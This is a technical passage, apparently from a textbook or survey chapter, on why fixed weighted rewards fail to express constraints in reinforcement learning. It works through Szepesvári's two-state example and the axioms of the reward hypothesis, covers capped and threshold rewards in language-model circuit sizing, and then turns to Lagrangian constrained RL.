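Of the three solutions, M is the best one that stays within the limit. It beats P only if w is below 4 and beats Q only if w is above 6, so no value of w gives it the highest score. A weighted sum can find only the solutions on the outer edge of the trade-off curve (its convex envelope), and M sits in a dent between P and Q. In a convex problem the curve has no dents, so the right coefficients recover the constrained solution, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem.

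Randomising removes the dent. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q earns 5 at an expected cost of 1, which is better than M. In any finite MDP, the combinations of expected reward and cost that randomised policies can achieve form a convex set. But even when the learner may randomise, choosing the right weight does not always solve the problem. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy" and refutes it with a two-state example.

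### Szepesvári's two-state example

There are two states, left and right, and two rewards: r0, which the designer wants to maximise, and r1, whose expected total must be at least 0. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0 under both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 under r0 and −1 under r1. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 under both. For simplicity, the discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.75.

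A policy is then just one number, the probability p of staying when on the left. Its expected totals are

$$J_0(p) = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75p,$$

$$J_1(p) = -0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 0.75p - 0.5.$$

The requirement J_1 ≥ 0 means p must be at least 2/3. Since J_0 falls as p rises, the best feasible policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. A deterministic policy that always moves earns 1 but violates the requirement, and one that always stays meets it but earns only 0.25.

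Merging the rewards with a fixed weight λ gives r0 + λ·r1. On the left, moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0.

- If λ is below 1, moving is better, so the best policy always moves and violates the requirement.
- If λ is above 1, staying is better, so the best policy always stays and over-complies, earning half of what it could.
- If λ is exactly 1, moving and staying both earn 0, so every policy ties.

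With the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is 1, every policy scores equally well, including the one that always moves, so a learner given this weight has no reason to choose p = 2/3. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even, so you can't choose a strategy just by knowing how the opponent plays. Playing at random is still the right strategy, because an opponent who could adapt would exploit any other. Similarly, a weight that rises whenever the policy violates the requirement can push the policy towards 2/3, while a fixed weight can't.

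The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, the best policy stays with probability 1/3. If it starts there at most half the time, the best policy always moves. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best whatever the mix of starting states.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A finite CMDP with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, so in a task with thousands of states and three requirements, a deterministic policy may come very close to the best, though this is not guaranteed. Szepesvári also points out that people may refuse randomised policies, for example in a self-driving car, because it is hard to explain or take responsibility for a random decision. Anyone who refuses them would have to accept the policy that always stays in the two-state example, which any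 λ above 1 selects, but would want M in the example with P, M and Q, which no weight selects.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These examples bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If the hypothesis is true, any specification can be expressed as such a reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals.

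Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over possible histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

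| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
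| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same first step before A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. |

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that each history has a utility and that the better prospect has the higher expected utility. The fifth is new and allows this utility to be split into a reward for each step.

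Abel and colleagues (2021) had already found goals that no such reward can express. In some of them, one policy counts as better than another even though both produce exactly the same histories, and Bowling and colleagues rule such goals out by assumption. Others break an axiom. Suppose a car must keep to the same side on two roads, either left on both or right on both. If both policies earn the maximum, left and right must each be a best action on each road, so a car that switches sides between the roads also earns the maximum. This goal breaks the fifth axiom, because the side used on the first road determines which side is better on the second. Abel and colleagues later showed that adding information to the state solves this kind of problem. Here the state would have to include the side the car has been using.

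A limit on expected cost breaks a different axiom, independence. Take P and Q again, with a limit of 1. P has no cost and no reward, and Q has a cost of 2 and a reward of 10. P is better than Q because Q exceeds the limit. Independence therefore requires P, mixed half and half with itself, to be at least as good as Q mixed half and half with P. The first mix is just P. The second has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5, so it meets the limit and is better than P.

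Continuity fails too. The even mix is better than P, and P is better than Q, so continuity requires some mix of the even mix and Q to be exactly as good as P. No such mix exists, because adding any amount of Q to the even mix raises its expected cost above 1, which makes it worse than P, and adding none leaves it better than P.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what it implies for goals. A defender of the axioms can object that once the coin has landed on Q, the agent carries out a policy that the designer had rejected. Whether that is a problem depends on what the limit is for. Suppose P and Q are ways of running a delivery van, and the limit is on fuel. If the limit is an average of 1 unit per van, it seems rational for a manager to use Q for half the fleet and P for the other half, while refusing to use Q for every van. An injury to a passenger is different, for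 the same reason as the drinks spilled on a single guest.

### What counts as expressing a goal

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate say that a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all policies, not just the best one, in the same order as the objective does. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

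They prove that, by this standard, a single reward can express a combination of several rewards only if the combination amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot express ranking policies by the number of thresholds they meet, or maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Fixed weights can fail even with one threshold. Suppose the only requirement is an expected cost of at most 1, and every policy that meets it is equally acceptable. A suitable reward would have to be some multiple of the cost. Policies with costs of 0 and 0.5 are equally acceptable, so the multiple must be zero. But then a policy with a cost of 2 gets the same reward, even though it violates the requirement.

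The result depends heavily on this strict definition. Skalse and Abate note that if a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that doesn't depend on the past. For a policy M, the reward can be 1 for each action M would take and 0 for any other. But the designer has to know M before writing this reward, and the purpose of training was to find M.

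The designer may instead want to mark one set of policies as acceptable and another as unacceptable. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Miura that constrained MDPs are strictly more expressive than single rewards for such tasks, so thresholds on expected totals can separate some sets of good and bad policies that a single reward can't.

### Limits on single episodes

A single reward can work when the limit applies to each episode rather than to an average. If the robot that carries drinks may spill at most 1 centilitre on each trip, the reward can depend on whether a trip stays within the limit. However, a spill of 0.8 centilitres is acceptable if nothing has been spilled before, but not if the robot has already spilled 0.5 on that trip. A reward that depends only on the current step can't distinguish these cases unless the state includes the running total.

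The designer can then give the robot a reward of 1 for delivering the tray with a total of at most 1 centilitre, and 0 otherwise. The expected return equals the probability that a trip succeeds within the limit, and there is no weight to tune. If speed matters too, the designer can keep the main reward and subtract a penalty when the running total first exceeds 1 centilitre. The penalty only has to be large enough to make breaking the limit a bad choice. For example, if a shortcut earns an extra 2 on average but breaks the limit once in 1,000 trips, the penalty must exceed 2,000.

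The theory supports this reply. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the reward at each step can then equal the change in utility that the step causes. In general this requires remembering the whole history, but for a limit on a total, one extra number is enough. Roy and colleagues already give their agents something similar, the rate at which each restricted behaviour has occurred so far in the episode.

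Skalse and Abate point out that in environments where every history leads to a different state, a reward can encode any transformation of the total. They object that writing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would stop working in a different one. This objection applies less to a running total, because the designer only needs a way to measure the cost.

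However, the reply doesn't cover a tolerance such as "at most 5% of trips may exceed 1 centilitre". This again limits an average, this time of a quantity that is 1 for a bad trip and 0 for a good one. A fast policy that exceeds 1 centilitre on 10% of trips fails, but mixing it evenly with a policy that never exceeds 1 centilitre lowers the rate to 5%, which passes. The mix can also be the better choice if the fast policy earns enough, so independence fails just as it did with P and Q. A single reward can make breaches as rare as possible, or ban them with a large enough penalty, but a fixed weight can't reliably hold them to a chosen rate.

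### When a fixed penalty is good enough

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for some objectives instead of making every objective a constraint. Penalties suit soft preferences, such as smooth movement, where less jerking is better but no particular amount is unacceptable. They also suit proxy measures with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. Ramirez and colleagues also grant that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result with familiar tools. Constrained methods can oscillate or fail to settle, and a requirement met in training may still fail on new data, though this is equally true of penalties.

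Apart from any optimisation problems, fixed weights can hide the relaxation of a non-negotiable requirement. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas relaxing a threshold visibly changes the specification. On the bench, with only A and B to choose from, reducing w from 41 to 39 switches the choice from a policy that drifts 0.3 units to one that drifts 1.8. Someone reading the reward code sees only a slightly different number. A designer can avoid this by reporting the drift limit and the measured drift alongside the reward, but the method doesn't require it.

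Their criticism also doesn't apply to penalties on the excess alone, which leave a policy unpenalised as long as it stays within the limit. This small change solves the cosine example. With ε = 0.5, minimise

$$\cos x + c\,\max(0,\ \sin x - 0.5).$$

Any c above about 1.73 now gives exactly π/6, so the designer needs a large enough coefficient instead of a precise one. In Szepesvári's example, penalising the shortfall in J_1 would likewise make p = 2/3 the unique optimum for any coefficient above 1. But J_1 is an average over many episodes, so no single step or episode shows whether it has fallen short. The designer can't give this penalty as an ordinary reward, because the learner would first need an estimate of the average.

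## Turning thresholds into a training reward

The most literal way to build thresholds into a reward is to give 1 for an episode that meets the specification and 0 for any other, as in the drinks example. Maximising this reward maximises the satisfaction rate, the share of episodes that meet the specification, but the learner gets almost no guidance until it succeeds. Most ways of adding guidance also change which policy scores highest.

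### Why a pass/fail reward teaches so little

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers often use to train language models, makes the problem easy to see. It samples several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and attempts with a negative A_i less likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

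Suppose a group has eight attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing. All eight fail about 92% of the time, so the learner learns nothing from most groups. At a 50% chance of passing, fewer than 1% of groups all pass or all fail. At 99%, all eight pass about 92% of the time, and most groups are wasted again. A pass/fail reward gives little information both when the task is very hard and when the learner has almost mastered it.

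### Capped scores in circuit design

Analog circuit sizing suits this approach well because designers usually start with targets that someone else has set. Given the layout of an amplifier, for example, the designer must choose the width and length of each transistor. A simulator then measures the gain (how strongly the circuit amplifies), the bandwidth (the range of frequencies it can handle), the power it uses and the phase margin (how far it is from oscillating by itself). Settaluri and colleagues treated sizing as a reinforcement learning problem in AutoCkt in 2020. Such systems typically learn to size one circuit layout at a time, whereas recent ones use a single language model trained to size many.

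Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLIC*, trained a small language model to adjust transistor sizes over several rounds of simulation. For each target, they divide the measurement by the target and cap the result at 1. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the scores are

$$r_k = \min\left(1, \frac{m_k}{q_k}\right) \text{ for gain and bandwidth,} \qquad r_k = \min\left(1, \frac{q_k}{m_k}\right) \text{ for power,}$$

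where m_k is the measured value and q_k the target. Phase margin scores 1 inside its permitted window and 0 outside.

Engineers also compare circuits by a figure of merit, a single number that combines the measurements. If it is uncapped, it keeps rising as any one measurement improves, whether or not the others are acceptable. The two designs below are invented. Both columns on the right average the three ratios with equal weights, but only the last column caps the ratios.

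| Design | Gain (at least 40 dB) | Bandwidth (at least 10 MHz) | Power (at most 2 mW) | Uncapped average | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 30 | 20 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Y fails the gain requirement but has twice the required bandwidth, so it ranks ahead of X on the uncapped average. Giving gain more than four times the weight of bandwidth would put X back in front, but the weight would have to be more than eight times as large to keep X ahead of a design with the same low gain and three times the required bandwidth. With the cap, bandwidth beyond 10 MHz adds nothing to the score, so it can't make up for the shortfall in gain.

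SLIC's full reward treats passing and failing designs differently. If a design misses any target, its reward is the average of the capped scores, held just below 1. If it meets every target, the reward is

$$1 + 0.5\,\bar z,$$

where z̄ is an average slack score between 0 and 1. For gain and bandwidth, slack counts in full at twice the target. Design X has almost no slack and would get about 1.02. The same design with 20 MHz of bandwidth would get about 1.18. Doubling a metric is still worth something, but only once the design has met all the other requirements.

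Xu and colleagues added the bonus for slack, which the specification itself doesn't require, mainly because of the uniform groups described above. With the bonus, eight passing designs with different amounts of slack earn different rewards, so the learner can still compare them. In a version of the system that skipped uninformative groups, the bonus raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points on familiar circuit layouts and by 12.1 on new ones. The bonus also leaves some margin in case the real circuit performs worse than the simulated one.

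The reward also must not give credit to circuits that don't work. A dead amplifier uses very little power, so it would otherwise get full credit for power consumption. SLIC therefore gives no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin unless the gain is positive, and withholds most credit if the frequency response has a peak of more than 6 dB. Without these checks, success fell by 4.3 points on familiar layouts and 7.0 on new ones.

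The tests covered 840 tasks on layouts used in training and 240 on six layouts that were not. A run succeeded if it met all four targets, to within 5%, in eight rounds or fewer.

| Model | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before any circuit training | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Small model after imitating a larger one | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning (SLIC) | 87.1% | 70.6% |
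| GPT-6 Astra, prompted only | 90.6% | 86.2% |

These are good results for a model with 4 billion parameters, but they came from simplified public transistor models. With a commercial manufacturer's device models, success dropped to about 56% on familiar layouts and 50% on new ones. Part of the drop may come from the targets, which the team had chosen using the simplified models and kept unchanged. Targets that can be met together in one manufacturing process may be harder to meet together in another.

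The 5% tolerance also helped during training. A model trained without it met the same relaxed test less often, at 81.7% and 60.1%, and also did worse when tested against the exact targets. Xu and colleagues suggest that a slightly looser threshold makes high rewards easier to find early on, after which the slack bonus keeps pushing the model towards the strict target.

For a single design, maximising this reward guarantees that the thresholds are met whenever that is possible, because every passing design scores at least 1 and every failing one scores less. Maximising a policy's expected reward doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose one policy always passes with almost no slack and averages 1.02. Another passes 70% of the time with full slack, scoring 1.5, and otherwise scores 0.9. The second policy averages 1.32, so the reward favours it even though it fails more often. These failures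 matter little in circuit design, where an engineer can simulate each circuit and discard the ones that fail, but the same reward would be a poor choice for a robot that gets only one try.

Comparing failing designs also brings back weights between the requirements. A capped average ranks a design with scores of 0.5, 1 and 1 above one with three scores of 0.8, though nothing in the specification justifies this. The choice of units similarly affects the ranking. Decibels are logarithmic, so Y's 30 dB earns 0.75 of the credit for gain even though its actual amplification is less than a third of the target.

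### Ramps near the threshold

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TL-GRPO*, trained a larger language model on circuit sizing with a reward that also stops rising at the target. Instead of a ratio, they use a ramp that starts a set distance τ before the threshold. For a measurement v that must be at least s, the score is

$$p(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & v < s-\tau \\ \left(\dfrac{v-(s-\tau)}{\tau}\right)^2 & s-\tau \le v < s \\ 1 & v \ge s. \end{cases}$$

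With a gain target of 40 dB and a ramp 4 dB wide, 36 dB scores 0, 38 dB scores 0.25 and 40 dB scores 1. The total score is the geometric mean across all M requirements, which is the Mth root of the product of their scores. A single zero makes the total zero, so design Y, at 30 dB, would score 0 overall.

A geometric mean makes it much harder for good results elsewhere to offset one bad failure, but, like a pass/fail reward, it can give no credit for partial improvement. One starting design in *TL-GRPO* met its limits on power and phase margin, but its gain was 64.6 dB against a target of 79.1, and its gain-bandwidth product was 0.023 MHz against a target of 0.59. It scored 0. An average of capped ratios would have given it about 0.71, and would have risen with any improvement in either failing measurement. With the ramps, improvements raise the score only once every measurement is close enough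 to its threshold to score above 0. The model reached that point in its first revision, which scored 0.24.

Li and colleagues allowed five rounds of simulation per task and kept the best design from any round. Their method compares attempts within each round, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole runs. On the eight circuits used in training, its average score was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for GRPO on whole runs and 0.56 for Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method. On four unseen amplifiers, its average fell to 0.35, still above Bayesian optimisation at 0.17 and the best prompted language model at 0.26.

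These are average scores, not pass rates. A design that meets three of four requirements and scores 0.885 on the fourth has a geometric mean of 0.97, so an average of 0.97 could come from designs that all narrowly fail. SLIC's results are easier to interpret for this reason. The comparisons in both papers also provide little evidence about the cap's effect, because all the models trained with reinforcement learning used rewards that limit credit beyond the target.

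A score of 1 means that a design meets every requirement, and exceeding the requirements earns no extra reward. Below 1, the reward designer's choices act as weights on the requirements. The ramp for an upper limit uses a cube, while the ramp for a lower limit uses a square, so a circuit halfway down the ramp scores 0.125 for excess power but 0.25 for insufficient gain. The width of each ramp also affects the score. Li and colleagues set the widths in proportion to the targets, and they acknowledge that their reward may not be the best one in theory.

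### Robustness as a reward

A circuit's score comes from one set of measurements, but many robot requirements apply over a stretch of time. Atasever and colleagues therefore scored their four-legged robot using the robustness of temporal logic formulas, which is the signed margin by which a run meets or misses each formula. They used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, to generate the formulas but not the numbers in them. For example, a formula might require the body's tilt to always stay below an angle φ_max without giving φ_max a value.

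The team set the limits using 50 recordings of an expert controller in each of three speed ranges, with 500 time steps per recording. They used a high quantile of the expert's errors as the upper limit on an error, and a low quantile of a safety quantity, such as body height, as its lower limit. For example, if the expert's speed error stays below 0.2 metres per second in 95% of steps, the upper limit could be 0.2.

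A filter removed formulas that the experts usually violate by keeping only those whose median robustness over all points in the recordings was at least zero. This filter can conflict with the quantiles because most formulas require a condition to hold "always" over a window of recent steps. If experts stay within a limit in 95% of steps and their lapses are independent, they stay within it for 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, so the filter would drop the formula. Real lapses cluster together, which weakens the effect, but a reasonable limit could still fail because the window is too long.

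The surviving formulas fall into three groups, for safety, tracking the commanded speed and the pattern of footfalls. Within each group, a smooth version of the minimum combines the margins into a single value μ. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = w_{\text{safe}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{safe}}) + w_{\text{track}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{track}}) + w_{\text{pattern}}\tanh(\mu_{\text{pattern}}).$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which stops one very large margin from dominating the rest. A margin of 1 becomes 0.76 and a margin of 2 becomes 0.96, so a larger margin always increases the reward, but by less and less.

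This is again a weighted sum, with three weights that the designer sets by hand. Suppose all three are 1 and the footfall term stays the same. A policy with safety and tracking margins of 0.1 each gets about 0.20 from those two terms. One that breaks a safety limit by 0.1 and tracks the speed with a margin of 0.5 gets 0.36. The second policy scores higher even though it violates the specification, so maximising the reward doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe. The squashing also doesn't solve the problem of mixed units, because it happens after the minimum is taken.

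The team tested each trained policy in simulation at nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. The table gives the number of speeds at which every run stayed within 15% of the command.

| Source of the reward | Without gait requirements | With gait requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hand-written reward | 7 | not tested |
| Formulas written by people | not tested | 9 |
| Formulas from GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 |
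| Formulas from Qwen 3.6 | 5 | 9 |
| Reward code from GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 |

Formulas did no better overall than having a language model write the reward code directly; the two GPT-5.5 rows have the same totals. Qwen's formulas did best at high speed when they included gait requirements, but at the five lowest speeds the robot didn't use the prescribed gait. Only the formulas written by people led to the right speed and the right gait throughout.

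With Qwen's gait formulas, the policy followed the speed command in every run when the window was one step long, but in only 28% of runs when it was 30 steps. An "always" formula takes its score from the worst moment in the window, so a single stumble keeps the reward low for the next 30 steps, whatever the robot does in them, and the learner can't easily tell which action caused the low score. Short windows avoid this but lose most of what temporal logic was supposed to add, since a formula over one step is hardly different from an ordinary threshold.

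### Ranking safety above the target and comfort

The three-term sum lets the agent trade safety against the other two terms. Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) is designed to build an order of importance into the reward. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) divides requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a race track, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is to complete a lap, and comfort includes gentle steering and smooth control.

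Each requirement gets a score from 0, for the worst possible violation, to 1, for meeting it. As in the circuit examples, going beyond the threshold adds nothing. HPRS then multiplies each score by the scores of all the requirements that rank above it. With one safety score S, one target score T and three comfort scores, the total is

$$\Psi = S + S\,T + S\,T\,(C_1 + C_2 + C_3).$$

A parked car is perfectly safe and comfortable but makes no progress, so S = 1, T = 0 and each C = 1. A plain sum gives it 4, which is more than the 3.3 for a car halfway round the track with comfort scores of 0.6. With the product weights, the parked car gets 1 and the moving car gets 2.4. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same weights and argues that no linear combination can express this dependence between requirements.

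The products weaken the trade-offs but don't remove them. A car halfway round with comfort scores of zero gets 1.5, while a perfectly comfortable car 40% of the way round gets 2.6. Comfort can therefore still outweigh progress towards the target, and every extra comfort requirement makes this more likely. Giving every requirement the same coefficient is also a choice of weights, even though the formula doesn't show any. The choice of worst possible violation affects the weighting too, because it sets the scale of each score.

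What limits the damage is the way HPRS uses Ψ. The learner doesn't receive Ψ itself. It receives a basic reward for reaching the target, plus the change in Ψ at each step:

$$R'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \Psi(s_{t+1}) - \Psi(s_t).$$

This is called potential-based shaping because Ψ works like height on a hill, where the car loses on the way down whatever it gained by climbing. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final Ψ minus the initial Ψ. If Ψ is zero after the episode ends, as is usual, the shaping adds −Ψ(s_0) in total, whatever the policy does. The learner gets a signal at every step, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

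However, this guarantee also means that comfort does not affect which policy is optimal. If the basic reward depends only on the target, a smooth lap and a jerky lap are equally good. The comfort requirements can still affect which policy an imperfect learner finds, which may be useful in practice.

Safety has only slightly more protection. A collision ends the episode, so the car loses any reward it would have earned later. Suppose a risky line through a corner completes the lap in 95% of attempts and crashes in the other 5%, while a cautious line never crashes but runs out of time in 20%. If the basic reward is 1 for a completed lap, the risky line scores 0.95 and the cautious one 0.80, so the optimal policy takes the risky line despite its crashes. *Safe Policy Improvement* avoids this by moving safety from the reward into a constraint, so the shaping covers only the target and comfort.

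HPRS did better than the methods it was compared with on five simulated control tasks, and the team also transferred trained policies to small physical racing cars. These results support using HPRS to speed up learning. They don't change the argument about the optimum, because a trained policy can be comfortable and safe even if the reward doesn't guarantee either.

### Learning a reward from tests

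All the rewards so far use a formula written in advance. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Wu and Ke have the system learn the formula instead. They start from satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough on every count. For example, a driver wants to arrive safely, legally and within a certain time, but not necessarily as fast as possible.

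The designer writes two kinds of test, each taking a whole trajectory (the record of states and actions in an episode) as input. Pass-fail tests return 1 or 0 and define success, while indicative tests return a number that guides learning. For CartPole on the crowded bench, the pass-fail tests could check the three requirements, and the indicative tests could return the number of steps, the angle and the drift.

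Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system compares pairs of trajectories and uses the results to train a return function R(τ), a small neural network that turns the indicative test results into one number.
3. It fits a reward for individual steps, so that the rewards in each trajectory add up to roughly R(τ).
4. It updates the policy using these rewards.

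In the second step, the network learns from the comparisons in much the same way as a system that learns from human preferences. It estimates the probability that trajectory τ₁ is closer to success than τ₂ as

$$P = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}},$$

and training adjusts R to make these estimates agree with the comparisons. If the two returns are 2 and 1, the estimate is 73%. An extra penalty discourages the returns from changing too much between updates.

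A lexicographic rule, rather than a person, compares the trajectories. It goes through a list of criteria in order and decides on the first one that separates the two trajectories. Pass-fail tests come before indicative ones. A trajectory that passes more tests counts as closer to success, and so does one that passes harder tests. Indicative measures where the policy is still weak get priority over other indicative measures. Two trajectories that pass everything are tied, so the comparisons give no credit for doing better than the thresholds require.

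Yu and colleagues consider the distance from each trajectory to the nearest one that passes every test. They prove that if a smaller distance never means a lower return, then optimising a policy for that return leaves it at least as close to the set of fully successful policies as it was before. The proof covers maximum-entropy methods, which reward a policy for keeping its behaviour varied. In the idealised version, optimising multiplies the probability of each trajectory τ by e^{R(τ)/α}, where R(τ) is its return and α controls how much variety counts, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

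Suppose a policy produces three trajectories equally often, with distances of 0, 1 and 2, so the average distance is 1. With R = −d and α = 1, one round changes their probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the average distance falls to about 0.42. The policy now passes 67% of the time instead of 33%. A second round would raise the pass rate to about 87%.

The theorem rules out moving away from success but doesn't guarantee any progress. A return function that gives every trajectory the same value satisfies the condition, and optimising it leaves the policy unchanged. The theorem also assumes that returns follow the true distance, which nobody can compute because the successful trajectories are unknown at the start. The lexicographic rule approximates this distance and can be wrong. For example, suppose a CartPole run meets the angle limit but lasts 424 steps instead of 425 and drifts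 0.51 units instead of 0.5. It passes only one test, so the rule ranks it below policy A's run, which passes two but drifts 1.8 units. Most people would say that the first run is much closer to meeting the specification.

Going from R(τ) to individual rewards also loses information. A cart fails the drift test whether it strays past the limit once or a hundred times, but as with the spilled drinks, step-by-step rewards can't reflect this unless the state records earlier violations. R also depends only on the indicative results, so it can't distinguish a passing trajectory from a failing one if those results are the same. The designer therefore has to choose indicative tests that cover everything the pass-fail tests check.

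On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, Yu and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards. The designer doesn't set numerical weights for the objectives, though the network in effect learns some, and the order of the criteria determines what it learns. The method also has no setting for tolerating occasional failures. A successful policy must pass every test with probability 1, so one that fails one episode in a million doesn't qualify. In a noisy enough environment, there may be no successful policy for the learner to approach.

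## Constrained reinforcement learning: letting training set the weights

Another way to use thresholds is to keep the weighted sum of reward and costs but let the weights change during training. The weight on a cost rises while the agent exceeds the limit for that cost, and falls once the agent is below it. The designer states the limit, and training searches for a weight that makes the agent meet it. In optimisation theory these adjustable weights are called Lagrange multipliers, and Uzawa and colleagues proposed the basic procedure in 1958.

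### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The Lagrangian of a constrained MDP combines the expected return J_R(π), the expected costs J_{C_k}(π) and their thresholds d_k in one expression, with a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 for each constraint:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

Each bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds a limit. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that make the whole expression as small as possible. If the policy exceeds a limit, the opponent can choose an enormous multiplier for it, and the expression falls without bound. If the policy meets every limit, no bracket is positive, so the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, which leaves J_R(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, so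 the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

has the same solution as the constrained MDP.

In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms λ_k d_k don't depend on the policy, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R(s,a) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, C_k(s,a).$$

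This is the fixed-weight formula with λ_k in place of w_k. While the policy stays fixed, the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ_k is −(J_{C_k}(π) − d_k). A step downhill, cut off at zero, is

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_{C_k} - d_k)\big),$$

where η is a step size and Ĵ_{C_k} is the measured cost of the current policy. The cut-off matters because a negative multiplier would pay the agent for incurring the cost.

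Suppose an agent may spend at most 1% of its time in lava. Each step in lava has a cost of 1, any other step has a cost of 0, and we measure the average cost per step. The multiplier starts at 0, its updates use a step size of 10, and the measurements are invented.

| Update | Time in lava | Excess over 1% | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.05 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
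| 2 | 3% | 0.02 | +0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5% | −0.005 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

At first, the agent trains on R alone and has no reason to avoid lava. After the first update, each step in lava subtracts 0.5 from its reward. The agent spends less time there but still exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.7. By the third measurement the agent is under the limit, and the multiplier falls slightly. The multiplier settles only if the agent spends exactly 1% of its time in lava, or if the multiplier falls to zero and the agent still stays within the limit. In the second case, the limit doesn't affect the result.

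### What the designer still chooses

The designer now supplies a limit of 1% instead of a weight such as 0.65. They still have to write the cost functions, and no multiplier can make up for a lava detector that misses the edges of the pool. They also have to choose the step size and the main reward, which ranks the feasible policies.

The step size affects how quickly the multiplier reaches a useful value. At 0.1 instead of 10, the first update above would add only 0.005, so it would take 100 equally bad measurements for the lava penalty to reach 0.5 per step. At 1,000, the first update would add 50, which might make the agent avoid the goal as well as the lava. An agent can be at most one percentage point below a 1% limit, so each later update could subtract at most 10, and the multiplier would take at least five updates to return to zero.

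A usable step size seems easier to find than a usable weight. For the classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty coefficients and as multiplier step sizes. None of the coefficients met the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. With the five smallest step sizes, the multiplier grew too slowly for the classifier to meet the target before training ended. Updating multipliers added about 5% to the training time on this task and under 2% on the task of removing a network's connections. Both were supervised learning tasks, so they don't show how robust the step size is when an agent's behaviour determines the data it collects.

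The plain updates can also fail to converge, as they do on the cosine example, where no fixed coefficient gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as past ones. With enough damping, they got the right answer for all eight limits they tried, but the amount of damping is another setting to choose.

### Turning totals into rates

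Roy and colleagues developed their version of the method for video-game characters, working with the games company Ubisoft. Ubisoft's account of the project uses jumping as an example. It's hard to say how large a penalty each jump deserves, but a designer can easily say that a character should jump at most 10% of the time.

To make such limits possible, they use only indicator costs, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The expected discounted total of an indicator cost is

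$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behaviour } k), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t,$$

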